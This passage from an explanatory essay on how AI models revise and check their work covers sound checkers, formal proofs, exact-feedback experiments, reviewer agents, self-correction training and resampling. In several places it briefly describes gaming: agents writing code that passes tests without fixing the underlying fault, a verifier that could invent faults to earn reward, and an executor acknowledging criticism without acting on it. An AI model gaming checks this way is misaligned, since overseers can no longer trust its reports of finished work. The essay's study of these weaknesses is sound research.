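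A reliable checker also keeps revision from spoiling right answers, provided that it accepts every right answer and the loop stops as soon as it accepts one. The harm rate is then zero, so another round either helps or changes nothing. Gao and colleagues' small model kept revising programs it had already got right. It would have lost none of them if the loop had stopped at the first program to pass a full set of tests.

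To trust the loop's output, you also need a sound checker, which is one that never accepts a wrong answer. Tests that cover only part of the requirement aren't sound. Suppose each draft has a probability p of being right, and the tests accept every right draft and a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps writing independent drafts until one passes, the probability that this draft is right is

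p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 30% and f = 20%, that is 68%. More retries can't raise this figure, because they only make it more likely that some draft passes. Better tests that lower f to 2% would raise it to 96%. Real drafts aren't independent, since the agent sees which tests failed. It may then fix the underlying fault, or it may just write code that passes those tests without fixing it.

Proof checkers, programs such as Lean and Rocq that verify every step of a formal proof, come closest to being sound. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes,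 into formal specifications. A fuzz test can miss a bug that only a rare input triggers, but Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB could crash the test programs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. That is too much for any person to review, but Rocq can check it. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

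A proof checker verifies a proof only against the statement it is given. When a team of Claude agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, a standard library of formal mathematics. The second check was needed because Lean would also have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

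Software rarely has a ready-made statement to compare with. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the server example supports them. A script that averages the logged costs at X = 0 could be proved never to crash and to compute the average exactly, and it would still return 1.5 instead of 3. To catch the mistake, the specification would have to require the expected cost if somebody holds X at 0, and writing that down takes the causal understanding the agent lacked.

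### Can models act on exact feedback?

Even perfect feedback helps only if the model can use it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using writing tasks that a program can check completely. One kind of task required an exact number of words and the inclusion of certain words or phrases. After each draft, the program reported the current and required length, how many words to add or delete, and any required words or phrases that were missing. Other tasks required words in particular positions, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. Nineteen models attempted 480 tasks of each of the three kinds, with up to eight revisions per task.

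The table shows the share of exact-length tasks that some of the models had completed by each stage. The figures can't fall, because the loop stops at the first success.

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
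| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Retries alone can't explain the highest scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written nine independent drafts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 38% of tasks. It completed nearly all of them, so it must have used the feedback. It averaged 99.8% across all three kinds of task, while Qwen3 1.7B averaged 17.4%.

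Llama 3.1 8B did far better on exact length than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large, so size doesn't explain the differences between the weaker models. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain them either, because when Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the others. Llama also did better on the other models' drafts than on its own, though those drafts may have been easier to repair.

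Jiang and colleagues also found that Qwen3 30B-A3B, one of the weaker models, typically left the length unchanged whether the program asked it to delete ten words or add twenty. Of the exact-length runs that failed, 84.8% repeated an earlier draft word for word. Once a run started repeating drafts, it was much less likely to succeed.

The old conversation seems to be part of the reason models repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues took 203 runs in which two small models had started doing this, and deleted the earlier exchanges but kept the current draft and its feedback. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. Allowing more revisions didn't help much either. Of 144 failed runs that they continued to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's.

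Counting words is hard for a language model because it processes text as tokens, which often don't match whole words. An agent with a Python tool could count them with code, so the low scores may exaggerate how badly small models use feedback in general. But word counts can't explain all of the difficulty, because on the tasks that required particular words or positions, feedback raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 71.9% to 99.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's only from 44.8% to 54.8%.

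### A separate reviewer

Reviewing the work in a fresh session helped Claude Opus 4.6 very little in Song's experiment. Many agent systems go further and give the review to an agent with its own role. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such arrangements on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Every agent in the main experiment ran the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

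In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with advice. In the open discussion, three equal agents work on one shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

| Measure | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct criticism after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
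| Repair rate after criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved with the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Average tokens per problem | 400,351 | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer was the better critic, but the executor usually ignored it. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The executor also ignored most false warnings, so it kept right answers as well as wrong ones. Similarly, when a model revises its own work, its general readiness to change answers seems to link how often it fixes wrong ones to how often it spoils right ones.

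Yang and colleagues then changed how the pipeline delivers criticism. When the executor had to acknowledge each criticism explicitly, it changed its answer even less often (17.5% of cases), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Apparently it could satisfy the instruction by acknowledging a criticism without acting on it. Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%.

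Yang and colleagues see the second change as evidence that criticism works better when the solver can't easily bypass it. Their figures only partly support this. Putting criticism in the working context raised accuracy, but uptake fell, with the executor changing its answer after 22.7% of correct criticisms, compared with 33.6% in the original pipeline. In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B, the discussion again had much higher uptake, 74.2% against 9.2%, but the overall ranking of the methods changed. Criticism can't help if the solver ignores it, but uptake doesn't predict which system will solve more problems.

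Both arrangements also used a lot of computing power. Answering each problem once, the same model solved 56.8% of them with 18,385 tokens. The pipeline used 22 times as many tokens and the discussion 34 times as many. On the easiest problems, they gained at most about two points over one agent working alone with retries. The comparison didn't include a majority vote over 20 or 30 separate answers, so the gain can't all be credited to review.

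### Training a model to correct itself

In their 2024 paper on SCoRe, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two problems with teaching self-correction by fine-tuning a model on examples of successful corrections. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. The model also tends to learn the shortcut of giving its best answer first and repeating it almost unchanged.

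SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts instead. The first stage rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This makes it harder for the model to succeed just by improving its first answer and copying it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α is a positive number. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer brings a bonus of 2, replacing a right answer with a wrong one brings a penalty of 2, and repeating an answer brings neither.

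Before this training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to reconsider lowered its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The published counts imply that the recovery rate rose from about 10% to 15% while the harm rate fell from 30% to 2%, so the model had mainly learned to keep its correct answers.

SCoRe needs known answers to calculate its rewards. A written mathematical proof has no single answer to check against, so DeepSeek trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. It learned from proofs that experts had scored. A verifier rewarded only for correct scores could invent faults in a bad proof and still be rewarded, so a second model checks whether the listed faults are real.

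The proof generator learns from the verifier's marks. It must also assess its own proof, and its reward is, in simplified form,

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for a wrong proof if it rates the proof as wrong, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. Its reward is therefore higher when it finds the faults in a proof, and higher still when it fixes them before submitting. As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to grade, so DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on these proofs and trains it on the combined verdicts. Using a lot of compute at test time, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its verifier is still a language model, so the verifier's approval is weaker evidence that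 a proof is correct than Lean's.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) trains a verifier for questions whose answers depend on facts from several documents. The answering model works in small steps, each stating one relation between two things. After each step, the verifier checks whether the documents support it, and if they don't, explains the fault and suggests a correction. The verifier is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on 11,500 examples. Most of these are correct chains of reasoning into which another model inserted an error.

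Kwon and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized answering models on 3,000 questions. When these models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Accuracy with the trained verifier was 8.8 points higher than with the strongest alternative. The answering models already had the same documents as the verifier, so the gain came from better interpretation of those documents rather than from new facts. However, the verifier was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, and the researchers had removed questions for which they could find no complete chain of evidence. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

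### More attempts instead of critique

Critique uses computing power that the model could use to solve the problem again. The simplest alternative is to sample several answers and take a majority vote, which works when the wrong answers differ from each other, so that the right answer is the most common. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods in their 2023 paper on self-correction, using GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems. Several copies of the model that debated their answers scored about 83%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers, the same number as the debate used, scored 88%.

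Resampling works even better with a good checker. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning, and found that retrying until a sound checker accepted an answer gave most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback. Resampling helps less with exact word counts, because GPT-5.6 Sol would rarely hit them by chance. Critique seems most useful when a small repair would succeed but a fresh attempt probably wouldn't.

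Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, argue for combining the two. Their method draws eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then takes a majority vote. They also tested a version without the critique step. The table compares both versions with a plain majority vote over eight solutions.

| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Refined without critique | Refined with critique |
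|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Refinement beats the plain vote in every row, but most of the gain doesn't come from critique. On MATH500, the smaller model gained 26 points from rewriting and correcting alone, and adding critique gained only 2.4 more. Some of the 26 points may come from fixing answers that were incomplete or in the wrong format. On AMC, each question is worth 2.5 points, so the gain from critique is one or two questions.

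The plain vote also used far less compute than refinement, with eight calls to the model against 104. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of solutions equal and not the total compute. If generating eight solutions takes eight times as much compute as generating one, their published differences imply that refinement used about 6 times as much compute as voting did with the larger Qwen model and about 34 times as much with the smaller one. They argue that more samples would mostly repeat the same lines of reasoning, which is plausible, but they didn't test a vote with the same total compute. Choosing among the eight solutions with a separate scoring model came close to refinement for Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 23.3% against 24.9%.

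A worked example from Bilal and colleagues shows how noisy a critique can be. In a geometry problem, triangle ABC has AB = BC and the unknown angle is 28°. The selected attempt gives 28° at every stage. In the second round, the critique objects to a faulty step but proposes an equation whose solution is a negative angle. The model then writes a new argument, which Bilal and colleagues describe as the attempt's first valid one, but it treats the angles at B and C as equal, when AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal. Another of the eight attempts is right in rounds two and three and wrong in round four. The vote is still correct, by five to three, because enough of the others keep the right answer.

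A fair comparison of critique and resampling has to give both methods the same total compute, counting the tokens read as well as those written. Both also need the same information, so if the critique loop stops when an answer key or a test accepts the answer, the resampling loop should have the same key or test. Both should choose the final answer by the same rule too, since a vote over refined answers differs from a single unrefined answer in both refinement and voting. Lin and colleagues' comparison wasn't fair either, because they gave their consistency filter far more compute than its baseline.

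Kumar and colleagues came closer to a fair test of SCoRe by comparing methods with the same number of answers per problem, although the model also has to read its first attempt when it revises. With 32 answers, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making half of the answers revisions raised it by 10.5. This suggests that revision can beat resampling once a model has learned to revise without making right answers wrong.

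### Work without a checker

Most of these results come from tasks with a definite right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which frontier agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, whose authors then graded the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and that the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

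METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in November 2026. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a gap, but showing that it is growing would take repeated measurements of the same open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks, and argues that the usual training methods also work on them but take longer. Both sides could be right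 about the present, since an agent can improve quickly at research and still produce papers that experts reject.

The remedies differ in how well they apply to such work. A majority vote needs answers that can match, and no two research plans are the same. A judge could choose among several plans instead, but the result would depend on the judge's taste, and a model judging the plans may favour its own. A separate reviewer faces the same difficulty, and nobody can measure its precision without an agreed list of real faults.

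Training a verifier works for written proofs because mathematicians largely agree on which proofs are valid. Experts agree much less on many other questions, such as which steps caused an agent's failure. A verifier trained on their answers to such questions could learn to predict an expert's judgement, but a high mark from it would be weaker evidence of correctness than a high mark from a proof verifier.

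External feedback is available for parts of most open-ended projects. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could have rerun the cases that its token limit had cut off. An agent can also repeat an analysis on new data, or check that a source contains the claim attributed to it. Retrying makes these checks less reliable, because some failures pass a noisy test by chance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol knew this when they repeated their training runs. A developer can guard against chance passes by counting every run, or by keeping back a final test that the agent can take only once.
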